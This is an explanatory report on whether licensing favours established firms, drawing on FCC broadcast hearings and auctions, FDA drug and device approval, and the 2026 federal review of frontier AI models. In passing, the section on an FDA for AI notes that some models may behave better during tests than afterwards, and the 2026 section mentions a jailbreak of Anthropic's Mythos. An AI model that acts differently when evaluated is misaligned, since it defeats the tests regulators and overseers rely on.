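| Sole owner | 100% | 40 | 10,000 |
| Sole owner | 100% | 36 | 8,100 |
| Sole owner | 100% | 30 | 5,625 |
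| Stamps, as the Commission counted his share | 100% | 40 | 10,000 |
| Stamps, if his partners' shares had counted | 25% | 40 | 2,500 |

Because the formula squared the hours, a difference of four hours a week could decide a case. A newcomer who knew nothing about broadcasting or the town but promised 40 hours would beat a veteran local broadcaster who promised 36. In one case, an applicant lost even though its proposed owner-manager had 31 years of broadcasting experience and its rival's owners had none.

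The last two rows show the effect of paper ownership. The Commission ignored the shares of limited partners and non-voting shareholders if they had agreed to stay out of the business. It therefore treated Stamps as if he owned all of Anchor, although he owned a quarter of it. In another case, the managing partner received full credit although he held 10 per cent of the firm's equity, for which he had paid $10.

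These rules helped people without much money attract investors, which was a reasonable aim. But they also let investors who would never work at a station get full credit by finding someone who would promise to. The criterion was difficult for a company with several stations to meet honestly, since one owner cannot work full time in two towns. In that sense it favoured newcomers, particularly those who were best at arranging their ownership to fit the formula.

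### Why the court struck it down

The Commission argued that owners who worked at their stations had better incentives to serve the public and obey the rules, took more interest in the station, and heard more about what the community needed. It also claimed that integration was more objective than other ways of predicting good service.

The argument about incentives did not fit the Commission's scoring, which counted owners' votes rather than the money they had at stake. The manager who paid $10 for his share had little to lose. On interest in the station, Williams pointed out that executives often supervise several activities without being apathetic about any of them. Yet an owner who spent every morning at the station would have earned little credit, and one who spent less than 20 hours a week there would have earned none. He was equally doubtful of the argument about information. Galaxy,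 which had by then joined Bechtel's attack, called the idea that people flock to their local studio to give their views "sheer myth". Long residence in a town seemed a much better way to learn its needs, but it could only add to an integration score and could not overcome a rival's clear lead.

The scoring was not very objective either. The Commission had no data to support squaring the hours, and it usually accepted an applicant's promised hours unless a rival gave it reason not to. Its staff also had to decide which jobs counted as management. In 1982 the Review Board counted a community affairs director as a manager, but in 1988 it did not count a director of public and community affairs at another station as one, and it didn't mention the earlier case.

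Worse, the Commission did not know whether winners kept their promises. After a year, a winner had to report any changes from its integration plan, but it apparently faced no penalty for abandoning the plan if it had been sincere when it applied. After that year, it could sell the station to an owner who would never visit it. *A New Trial for Solomon*, Petro's 1996 law review comment, recounts that Commissioner Lee had foreseen this problem in 1965. Bechtel repeatedly asked the Commission to name one winner that had kept to its integration plan for an appreciable time. The Commission did not name any, though Williams assumed that such stations existed.

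After 28 years, the Commission also had no evidence that integration had produced any of the benefits it had predicted. Courts normally defer to an agency's predictions, but Williams wrote that relying on unverified ones eventually "begins to look a bit threadbare". He held that the criterion was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision without a reasoned basis. He ordered the Commission to reconsider Bechtel's application without using the criterion.

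Williams also argued that if owners made better managers, ordinary companies would insist on having owners manage. The Commission replied that McDonald's required its franchise holders to help run their restaurants. Williams answered that in 1971 only 12 per cent of fast-food franchise contracts had required a full-time owner-manager. This comparison with business is the weaker part of the opinion, because companies choose managers to make money, and a station could make money without serving its town in the way the Commission wanted. The lack of evidence and enforcement is harder to excuse, because the Commission could have checked on past winners at any time.

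Part of the opinion's reasoning applies to any published criterion. Like Commissioner Hyde in 1965, Williams expected applicants to copy or feign whatever the agency rewarded, which would make the criterion a poorer predictor. Before 1965, an owner who offered to work at a station was probably interested in broadcasting, but once the offer could win a licence worth millions, any well-advised applicant would make it. In a brief for another case, the Justice Department described an applicant who had pledged to leave her job at a Charlotte radio station, move to another town and manage a new station there full time. A hearing could not easily establish whether such a pledge was sincere.

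### The freeze

In February 1994 the FCC stopped deciding comparative cases, including contested renewals, while it decided how to proceed. The freeze held up at least 48 hearings, and the D.C. Circuit returned at least 12 more cases to the agency. About 80 cases settled after the FCC waived its limits on payments to applicants who withdrew. According to Petro, one contest for a radio station had lasted more than ten years, and by then one applicant had died, another had divorced, and only three of the original sixteen remained.

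The court had not objected to the diversification criterion, so the Commission could in principle have kept preferring applicants with few other media holdings. But it had treated local residence, civic work and experience mainly as additions to an integration score, so it would have had to give each a new weight and defend that weight in court.

### Renewal without rivals

Congress dealt with renewals first. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 set a standard that a licence holder must meet on its own, which now appears in the U.S. Code's *Application for license*. The Commission must renew a broadcast licence if, during the last term:

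- the station has served "the public interest, convenience, and necessity";
- the licence holder has committed no serious violations of the Communications Act or FCC rules; and
- any other violations do not add up to a pattern of abuse.

The Commission may not consider whether someone else would serve the public better. It can accept rival applications only after it has refused renewal. If a station fails the test, the Commission may grant a shorter or conditional renewal instead of refusing. The rule covered renewal applications filed after 1 May 1995.

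This was close to the Pastore bill of 1969. The D.C. Circuit had stopped the FCC from adopting a similar policy on its own, but Congress could change the law.

The change made renewal more secure. Licence holders had almost always won their contests, but they had to pay for a hearing or a settlement, and a station with a poor record could in theory lose to a better applicant. After the 1996 Act, no rival could start a contest. This in effect replaced the renewal expectancy with stronger protection, since the Commission no longer had to weigh a holder's record against a rival's application. Congress also allowed licence terms of up to eight years, so stations faced the easier renewal test less often.

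The 1996 standard protects stations from competitors much better than from an agency that dislikes their programmes, because officials decide what serving the public interest means. In April 2026 the Commission ordered the Walt Disney Company's ABC stations to apply early to renew all their licences. In a notice the next month, the FCC (2026) listed early renewals, short-term renewals and hearings among the actions it may take against broadcasters that fail to serve the public interest, and described licence holders as trustees of the airwaves, "not permanent owners".

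### Auctions for new stations

The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 required the Commission to hold an auction when two or more applicants wanted the same new commercial station. It also ended the Commission's power to use lotteries, except for non-commercial educational and public stations, which were exempt from auctions.

Another exemption let existing television stations receive their first digital licences without bidding when broadcasting moved from analogue to digital. Auctions also applied only to "initial" licences, so stations did not have to bid to renew them. An entrant in 1998 had to buy the kind of licence that earlier broadcasters had received without paying the government.

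Those earlier awards were still valuable decades later. In an auction that closed in 2017, the government bought television channels back from broadcasters and sold the spectrum for mobile internet service. The sale raised $19.8 billion, of which $10.05 billion went to the broadcasters. Some of them had presumably bought their stations from earlier owners, so not all of that money was profit from a free licence.

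Congress let the Commission choose between auctions and hearings only for competing applications filed before July 1997. About 150 of these contests remained, with more than 600 applicants. In its *Implementation of Section 309(j) of the Communications Act* (1998), the Commission chose auctions for all of them, including the few in which a judge had already reached a decision. A routine hearing took three to five years or more, and the Commission saw little point in designing new criteria for old cases.

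The auction rules left much less for officials to judge. Applicants filed a short form during a set period and put down a deposit. Only the winner had to file a full application, which others had ten days to oppose. The Commission still checked whether the winner was qualified to hold a licence, but it no longer had to decide which applicant would run the best station.

Some applicants objected that auctions would produce stations less suited to small communities. The Commission answered that Congress had already settled the question, and that it was "far from clear" that an auction winner had less reason to serve its town than the winner of a hearing. After Bechtel, this reply was fair because the Commission had no evidence that hearings had chosen better broadcasters.

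The Commission's answer on cost was less convincing. Many applicants had already spent heavily on lawyers and engineers, and now had to find money for a bid as well. The Commission refunded hearing fees but not these other expenses. It noted that only existing applicants could bid, and expected the bids to reflect what all of them had already spent. But past legal fees do not change what a station is worth, so a wealthy applicant had no reason to bid less. A small applicant may also have already used up the money it needed for the auction.

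### The last renewal contests

About eight contested renewals remained from before the 1996 Act, and the Commission could not auction those. It considered reviving the two-stage procedure of its 1970 policy and thought it could persuade the D.C. Circuit to accept this after all, but decided that so few cases did not justify the litigation.

The incumbent and the challenger could present any evidence they thought relevant, except on the integration of ownership and management. Renewal expectancy remained the most important factor, and the Commission expected it to outweigh a challenger's advantages in most cases. The Commission also offered to waive its limits on settlement payments where a challenger had not filed for speculative reasons.

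Even these few cases took years. In 2001 an FCC judge was still deciding one about WTVE, a television station whose licence term had ended in August 1994. He had to consider other media holdings, signal coverage, local residence and broadcasting experience, much as judges had in the 1960s.

### The new-entrant credit

Congress had told the Commission to avoid "excessive concentration of licenses" and to give small businesses, and businesses owned by women or members of minority groups, a chance to take part. The Commission put off any credit based on race or sex, because recent Supreme Court decisions required stronger evidence for one than it had. Nor did it create a credit for small businesses, since most applicants for new stations were small by almost any definition. It gave a discount to new entrants instead:

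| Other mass media the applicant's owners control | Discount on a winning bid |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| One to three | 25% |
| Four or more | None |

Owners counted as controlling another outlet if they held more than half of it or controlled it in practice. Applicants that controlled certain media in the same area as the new station could not get the credit.

Suppose a newcomer with no other stations can pay at most $650,000. With the 35 per cent credit it can bid up to $1 million, because it pays only 65 per cent of its bid. If a company with ten stations drops out at $900,000, the newcomer wins with a bid just above that and pays about $585,000. The credit saves it about $315,000, which the government gives up. But if the larger company bids $1.2 million, the newcomer loses despite the credit.

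The Commission based the credit on an earlier preference in its lotteries for low-power television and some other services. Those lotteries gave an applicant with no other media a two-to-one advantage, however rich its rivals were, whereas the effect of a discount depends on how much rivals will pay. A 35 per cent discount lets a newcomer beat a rival willing to pay up to about 1.5 times as much, and a 25 per cent discount up to about 1.3 times as much.

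Resale rules made the credit harder to exploit than integration had been. A winner that sold its station within five years to a buyer that did not qualify for the credit had to repay the discount with interest, though the amount owed fell over time. The Commission adopted this rule partly because the court in Bechtel had complained that winners had to keep their promises only briefly. A winner that bought more stations did not have to repay any of the discount, because the Commission did not want to punish newcomers for succeeding.

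The credit also depended on what an applicant owned when it applied, which the Commission could check more easily than a promise to move to Selbyville. Paper arrangements were still possible, because an investor with 40 per cent of several stations could count as a new entrant if it did not control any of them in practice.

### Did auctions bring in new owners?

The evidence is thin. The Commission designed the credit before it had held any broadcast auctions under the 1997 law, so its order has no figures on who won them. Some commenters on its plans said that credits had helped small businesses compete in auctions for other kinds of licence. The Commission also expected most of the applicants in the old contests to be small companies. Only those applicants could bid in the auctions to settle the contests, so many winners were likely to be small with or without a credit, and the results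 would be weak evidence about auctions open to everyone.

Broadcasting as a whole became more concentrated. Brookings' commentary on the 1996 Act, *Governing the AI transition* (2026), says that concentration "rose sharply" over the following thirty years. Auctions are unlikely to be the main cause. The 1996 Act had also revised the limits on how many stations one company could own, and Campbell's *A public interest perspective on the impact of the broadcasting provisions* concludes that its broadcasting provisions often had harmful effects. Auctions also affected few stations at first. The 150 old contests were for new stations equal to roughly 1 per cent of the approximately 13,900 AM, FM and full-power television stations in the United States in May 1998. Even if newcomers had won every contest, large companies could have bought far more stations from existing owners.

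The usual objection to auctions is that they favour the rich. A company that already has several stations can often borrow more cheaply than a newcomer, and it can share staff and programmes among them, which makes another station worth more to it. It may also pay extra to keep a competitor out of its market, which doesn't benefit listeners. The bidding credit offsets these advantages only up to the size of the discount.

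Hearings had favoured the rich too, because applicants needed money for lawyers, engineers and years of delay. In an auction, most of what the winner spends goes to the public, and the losers keep their money. A newcomer can also see what price it has to beat. In a hearing, it could spend years on a case and lose because its owner had promised to work 36 hours a week at the station instead of 40.

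The objection is stronger where applicants do not hope to make money. The 1997 law also required auctions for a microwave service that schools and colleges used to transmit lessons. Educators told the Commission that they would have to spend teaching budgets on licences or not apply at all. The Commission sympathised but concluded that it had no choice under the law. It said it would ask Congress to clarify whether the law was meant to cover the service, and would hold the auctions unless Congress clearly exempted it. A college might use a channel very well but be unable to outbid other applicants, and a discount designed for new companies would not necessarily help.

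## Drug approval: a licence without a contest

In an FCC hearing, officials judged the quality of the applicants and had to reject all but one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also makes difficult judgements about quality, but it can approve one company's drug without refusing another's. If established firms do better at the FDA too, the contest cannot be the only source of their advantage.

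### How the FDA approves a drug

A company tests its new molecule on animals and then on people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity in healthy volunteers, and Phase II and III trials examine safety and effectiveness in patients. The company then submits a very large file of results, called a new drug application, and FDA staff decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approval regulation, in which the agency requires tests and can veto the product based on the results.

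Drug approval is a threshold licence, so two drugs for the same disease can both pass. A refusal is rarely final, because a company whose drug the FDA calls "not approvable" can come back with more data. Approval has no fixed term, so rivals have no renewal date on which to challenge it. The FDA's record is therefore evidence only about whether established firms find it easier to get new approvals, not about whether regulators favour licence holders at renewal.

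### Larger firms wait less

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has studied this question with several groups of co-authors. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) collected data on 867 new drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2000. They had usable review times for 766 and sales figures for only 459. Unlike most earlier studies, theirs included drugs that the FDA had not approved.

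Fifteen months after submission, the FDA had approved over 40 per cent of the drugs from companies with the highest sales, compared with 15 per cent of those from small companies. To separate the possible causes of this raw difference, the researchers used duration models, which estimate how long an application waits and treat an unapproved drug as still waiting. The FDA took about 25 months on average for the drugs it approved.

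| Difference between two applications | Estimated difference in approval time |
|---|---|
| Company sales of $5.8 billion instead of $2.1 billion | 2 months shorter |
| About 6 more previous submissions by the company | 3 months shorter |
| 30 previous submissions instead of 1 | 15 to 18 months shorter |
| Company about 51 years older | 3 months longer |
| Company based outside the United States | About 2 months shorter |

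These figures come from different versions of the model, so they cannot be added together. The result for foreign companies also weakened as the researchers accounted for more factors. The table still separates three meanings of "established". Large companies and frequent applicants waited less, but old companies waited longer than young ones of similar size and experience.

The two-month advantage of large firms in the first row may partly reflect better drugs. When the researchers left out unapproved drugs, the advantage shrank to less than one month, and they concluded that earlier studies had understated it. But this kind of model treats a drug that never wins approval like a drug with a very long wait. If small companies submitted more drugs that did not work, part of their apparent delay came from applications that the FDA may have been right to refuse. The researchers acknowledge that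 unapproved drugs are worse on average and that their method does not handle this well.

### Influence, familiarity or better applications

Political influence may not explain why large companies get faster decisions. Companies that spent more on lobbying got faster approvals in a simple comparison, but the effect disappeared once Carpenter and colleagues accounted for how many drugs each company had submitted before. The slower approvals for older and domestic companies also fit poorly with the theory that the industry controlled its regulator. These results are not strong proof that influence was absent, because the researchers applied lobbying figures from 1997 and 1998 to applications going back to 1979. They also note that most drug lobbying concerns other matters, such as research funding.

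Carpenter's own explanation is familiarity. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) presents a mathematical model of an agency that has no favourites and does not mind uncertainty for its own sake. Approving a dangerous product harms the agency's reputation, and a later recall does not repair the damage, so it benefits from waiting while each month of review brings more evidence. It approves a product once its estimate of the danger is low enough, and the less it knows, the lower that estimate must be. It can decide sooner when a company has applied before, because it has already learned something about how carefully that company works.

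In this model, a familiar company with a somewhat worse than average safety record can get approval before an unknown company whose product has identical test results. Carpenter concludes that faster approvals for large firms do not prove that the firms have captured the agency, because an impartial agency could produce the same pattern. The model shows only that this could happen, and it assumes that the agency remembers every past application perfectly, whereas real reviewers leave and take their knowledge with them.

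The drug data give this explanation some support. Accounting for previous submissions reduced the estimated effect of company size by about 30 per cent, and accounting for mergers as well reduced it by as much as 55 per cent. But the result differs sharply before and after the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which drug companies help pay for reviews. Before the Act, accounting for submissions and mergers removed about 63 per cent of the size effect, going by the study's coefficients. Afterwards it removed only about 7 per cent, although large companies had nearly the same advantage as before. Familiarity may explain much of the earlier advantage, but something else seems to have sustained it in the 1990s.

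Experience could also help because companies learn what FDA reviewers want and write better applications. Carpenter and colleagues think the learning happened mainly inside the FDA, because previous submissions mattered more for companies created by mergers. They argue that the staff of two merged drug companies already know the FDA, while the FDA has to get to know the new company. Merged companies submitted only 8 per cent of the drugs in the sample, though, so this is weak evidence for choosing between the two explanations. The researchers suggest that a better test would be whether the advantage shrinks when FDA staff turn over.

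Large companies may also have better drugs. Research that Carpenter reviews found that in 1990–1992 the FDA gave quicker approvals to firms with more research spending, employees and applications. It interpreted these traits as signs of quality that reviewers could reasonably use. The FDA's priority ratings, which it assigns before a review begins, only partly fit this explanation. Companies with more submissions were more likely to get a high rating, but companies with larger sales were not.

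### Does it help to be first?

Carpenter expected the first drugs for a disease to get quicker approval than later ones. Patients with no treatment press the FDA hard, and many stop once they have a drug that helps. After the FDA approved the AIDS drug AZT in 1987, it took longer to review the next few AIDS drugs, even though some were arguably better.

The evidence on this is mixed. In the 1979–2000 data, the tenth drug for a disease waited about two months longer than the first, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for broad types of disease. A larger study by Carpenter and six co-authors, *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010), covered 1,080 drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006. It found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the logarithm of a drug's place in the order was associated with a wait 3.6 months longer. Disease characteristics had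 a strong influence on this pattern and company characteristics did not, which suggests that it came from patients' demands rather than companies' influence. The study included only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, a restriction that Carpenter and colleagues had criticised in earlier work.

An early applicant does not have to be an established firm. A start-up with the first treatment for a neglected disease would benefit from the same pressure, while a large company with the tenth blood-pressure drug would not. But Carpenter argues that large companies gain overall because they can afford to enter new markets sooner and work on more diseases at once.

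Going first was a disadvantage for makers of medical devices, which the FDA also regulates. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* summarises research by Ariel Stern, who found that pioneering devices went through a longer regulatory process than the ones that followed. She estimated that the delay cost a pioneer at least 7 per cent of the product's expected lifetime revenue. The share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 per cent lower among pioneers than among followers. She concluded that uncertainty about how to regulate a new type of device mattered more than the novelty of the technology. A new licensing system for AI would probably create similar uncertainty for its first applicants.

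### The cost of reaching the threshold

Review time is usually the smaller part of the burden on a company. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main burden of approval regulation is the testing that comes before the agency's decision. Studies of submitted applications miss companies that gave up during testing or never began it.

Medical devices offer a way to see some of these missing companies. The FDA sorts devices into three classes and sometimes moves a device type into a class with lighter requirements. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared device types that the FDA moved with similar types that it did not. Approval in Class III, the strictest, generally requires clinical evidence and costs a company $75 million on average. Class II usually requires showing that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, at an average cost of $24 million. Both figures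 come from a survey of mostly early-stage companies. Class I generally requires only registration.

When the FDA moved devices from Class III to Class II, entry by companies that had never submitted a device rose by 600 per cent. Companies already making other devices also entered in much larger numbers, so the old requirements had deterred both groups. When devices moved from Class II to Class I, the number of new companies rose by 72 per cent, while entry by companies already making other devices did not change. In both cases the largest increases in innovation came from smaller firms with less regulatory experience. Rogers infers that knowledge of how to deal with the FDA stays inside the companies that have it.

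This is better evidence about newcomers than the drug studies, because it includes companies that the old rules had kept out. Serious injuries and malfunctions did not rise significantly after the first kind of change and fell after the second. But the devices were established products with known risks, and companies in Class I lost a legal defence against injury claims, which gave them more reason to be careful. Rogers says the findings concern improvements to existing technologies, so they do not show that lighter testing would be safe for frontier AI.

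### Applying the FDA model to AI

Proposals for an "FDA for AI" became common in 2023. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that allow drug regulation to work and ask whether frontier AI meets them, without endorsing or rejecting the idea.

The FDA can identify what it is regulating, because a molecule stays the same after approval. An AI model can change when someone trains it further or connects it to new software, and it is unclear how large a change should require a new approval. The FDA also knows most of what to look for. Researchers have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades, for example, and can estimate its probability from large trials. AI evaluators have no comparable statistics for catastrophic harm, and they tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Some models may also behave better during tests than afterwards.

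Timing is another difficulty, because an unapproved drug on a laboratory shelf does little harm, whereas someone could steal an unreleased AI model and use it. An agency might therefore have to control training as well as release, and it would need a way to detect companies that trained models without telling it. Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of well-established measures of catastrophic risk to be the greatest obstacles. They do not think these are necessarily permanent, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop. Under the 1906 law, the federal government could only remove drugs that were already on sale. In 1938 it gained the power to review their safety before they were sold, and in 1962 Congress added a requirement to prove that they worked.

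Carpenter and Ezell expect large developers to meet heavy reporting requirements more easily than smaller organisations that build models cheaply or modify existing ones, which would have less money and staff for compliance. Companies that build products on someone else's model may also lack the private information needed to test it properly. These are reasonable expectations about firms' capacity to comply, not measurements of how licensing has affected AI companies.

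They also suggest that approval regulation may work only where a few large firms dominate an industry, because an agency can keep track of a few firms more easily than hundreds, though they say there is no proof of this. If they are right, each additional developer would make the system harder to run, and officials would have a practical reason to prefer a concentrated industry even if no company lobbied for one.

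*Certified Safe* (2024), a report published when the most expensive models cost over $100 million to train, was more optimistic. It based its plan mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on requirements and an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document setting out how the developer could release it.

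The computing threshold would exempt companies that trained small models, and the report cited the small number of models above it as an advantage of the plan. It listed the burden of regulation as one of five main challenges and called for more research on reducing it. It also recommended strict security at the regulator to protect competition, presumably because officials would handle rival developers' secrets.

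The plan would be hardest on a company about to cross the threshold for the first time. The company would have to seek permission before training, when it had no comparable model to show the regulator, while an established developer could point to earlier ones. The cost of approval is unknown, but it would matter too. If it came to $75 million, as for a Class III device, it would add 75 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 7.5 per cent to that of a $1 billion run.

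### Without the contest

Under a threshold licence, a newcomer does not have to displace an existing licence holder. That requirement did more than any other feature of FCC hearings to protect existing stations. Officials also have no reason to weigh one applicant's experience against another's local ownership, so companies gain less by arranging their affairs to look better than a rival.

The remaining disadvantage for newcomers is mostly delay and expense. A first-time applicant could expect to wait well over a year longer than the most experienced drug companies, but it could still get approval. That is a smaller handicap than broadcasting challengers faced, but it is not trivial. Carpenter notes that a delay to one product can cripple a start-up that has no other income, while a large company can absorb it. The damage would be greater in AI if models went out of date faster than drugs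 do.

An agency that granted every application could therefore still favour established developers, by asking newcomers for more evidence or taking longer to decide on their applications. Its approval rate would not show this, just as the success rate of licence holders at the FCC did not show how many potential challengers had not applied.

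## The federal review of frontier AI models in 2026

No law gives a federal agency the power to refuse a frontier AI model as the FDA can refuse a drug, but in 2026 President Trump's administration began to influence when companies released their models. That June, two of the leading developers had models held back or shut off, and the same small group of companies later saw review rules that the public has not seen. The episode is an early test of whether federal review helps established firms, though it involves very few cases.

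### The June order

In April, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June, Trump responded with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a covered frontier model.

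The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under it, a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model still in development was covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days; and
- work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that would get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with its other trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the public may then have to wait.

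A May draft would have allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). The companies seem to have had some influence on the final figure, though they did not get 14 days.

The order also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to claim rights against the government in court.

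### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos open to the public. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a filing in a lawsuit over the government's records. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone.

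Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence to export something. Anthropic therefore needed a federal licence to serve foreign users, despite what the order of 2 June had promised. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". It notes that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted people of every foreign nationality. Commerce had also long treated an export of technology as a transfer of the technology itself, such as source code, whereas someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers. A company named Legion LegalTech challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

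The government cited a national security concern but did not disclose what it was. According to a letter from five senators, including Adam Schiff (US Senate, 2026), officials later described it as a narrow jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic and Commerce negotiated in private. On 26 June Commerce let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls, eighteen days after they began.

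### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but instead gave it to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying, "At their [the government's] request, we are starting with a limited preview". Sam Altman called it "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to reach general release as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

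The delay lasted only twelve days, but it went beyond the text of the June order. The order describes early government access and help in choosing partners. It does not provide for officials to decide when the early period ends and the public can have the model, which they appear to have done here.

### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished its framework by 1 August. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August officials discussed it with executives from leading AI companies.

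Most of what the public knows comes from people familiar with that discussion. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, said that the review would apply only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. It would exempt open-weight models from US companies, which anyone can download and run. The sources expected the rules to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not SpaceX or Meta. They also thought companies and the White House might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" meant.

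Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four federal bodies for the framework and its legal basis, and sued them on 1 September. It argues that the framework appears to be unclassified, because the order classifies only the tests and the government has already shown the framework to private companies. TechRadar reports that the White House has defended keeping parts of the evaluation secret. The framework was still unpublished in October.

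### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration's next steps concerned companies' internal safety. On 29 September it announced a second executive order and an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the industry over regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Days after the announcement, he set up the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law.

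The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on AI risks and began planning a system for companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The leaders still warned companies that slow reporting and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

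On 3 December the task force agreed deadlines with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The deadlines do not settle which models need federal review before release, or how a company can challenge a decision.

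### Voluntary review or licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do. The government sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets early access, and has told a company when it may release a model to everyone else. The group says the controls on Anthropic work as an implicit threat to other developers. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after Commerce had forced a rival's best models offline. Industry executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone found a safety problem afterwards.

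The administration can point to its disclaimer and to the lack of any penalty in the June order for developers that stay out. Commerce used a separate export power to impose controls on Anthropic over a particular security concern, and withdrew them within three weeks. OpenAI described what it received as a request.

The critics overstate their case when they say the administration punishes companies for not complying with the programme. The framework did not exist on 12 June, and the government's stated reason for the controls was a security problem, not a refusal to take part. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its narrower claim, that a leading developer could not treat the next request as optional, has more support. A company thinking of refusing would have to consider that the government had shut down comparable models at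 ninety minutes' notice, on a legal theory that no court had yet approved. However, neither case shows what would happen to a company that did refuse.

If the review is a form of licensing, it is closer to the FDA's than to the FCC's. The government did not rank Anthropic against OpenAI, and clearing one model did not prevent it from clearing another. But the threshold is secret and officials apply it case by case, so the system also has the main feature of discretionary licensing.

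### Who decides, and how a company can object

| Decision | Who makes it | Standard | Public reasons | Way to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is covered | NSA director, after consulting others | Classified tests | None required; officials may share results with developers | None in the order |
| Who gets early access | Officials and the developer together | Unpublished | None required | None in the order |
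| Controls on Mythos and Fable | Commerce Department | Export rules of disputed scope | An undisclosed security concern | Private negotiation; a lawsuit by another company |
| Wider release of GPT-5.6 | The administration; no official named | Unpublished | None | None known |

The senators asked the administration on 3 August to fill most of these gaps within 30 days. They wanted to know which officials make the decisions, what notice a company receives, whether it can submit technical evidence, and how it can appeal. They also asked about model changes that officials request informally while export controls remain a possibility, and how the government would ensure consistent treatment of developers with similar capabilities.

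Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of hacking ability could help people cheat on it or show attackers what to look for. But the government could keep its tests secret and still publish the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compares AI review with export rules on encryption, which for decades gave companies a published limit in bits while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She also notes that nobody has said when the 30-day period starts or what happens when it ends.

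Explaining a decision matters for competition as well as for fairness to the company concerned. The FCC had to publish an opinion and defend it, so judges could see that it had excused a licence holder's faults. If officials were easier on one AI developer than another in 2026, a rival would have no document to compare with its own case. Company executives also deal with officials in private as a normal part of the process, whereas the FCC disqualified three applicants for Miami's Channel 10 over private approaches.

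The Center for American Progress worries most about favouritism among large companies. It imagines a president holding back one developer's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. It also notes that the Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. No evidence shows that this dispute caused the June controls, but without published reasons the suspicion is hard to dismiss. Such favouritism would help whichever established firms had better relations with the administration, rather than established firms as a group.

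### Signs of an advantage for established firms

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, Semafor, 2026) reported that the White House previewed the framework with a select group of technology companies and generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its conversations. A company that knows the rules can judge early whether its next model is likely to be covered, schedule its tests, and tell customers when to expect the model. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) stresses this gap between the large companies that have read the rules and the smaller and open-source developers that mostly have not.

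The June order softens this a little by saying that developers should be able to ask whether a model is covered. But a newcomer would have to ask an intelligence agency about an unfinished product without knowing what the agency was looking for.

On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. In a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that secrecy puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. They warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some details. Their warning is plausible, but they gave no example of a small developer that lost time or customers, and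 most of them are advocacy groups with no models of their own to release.

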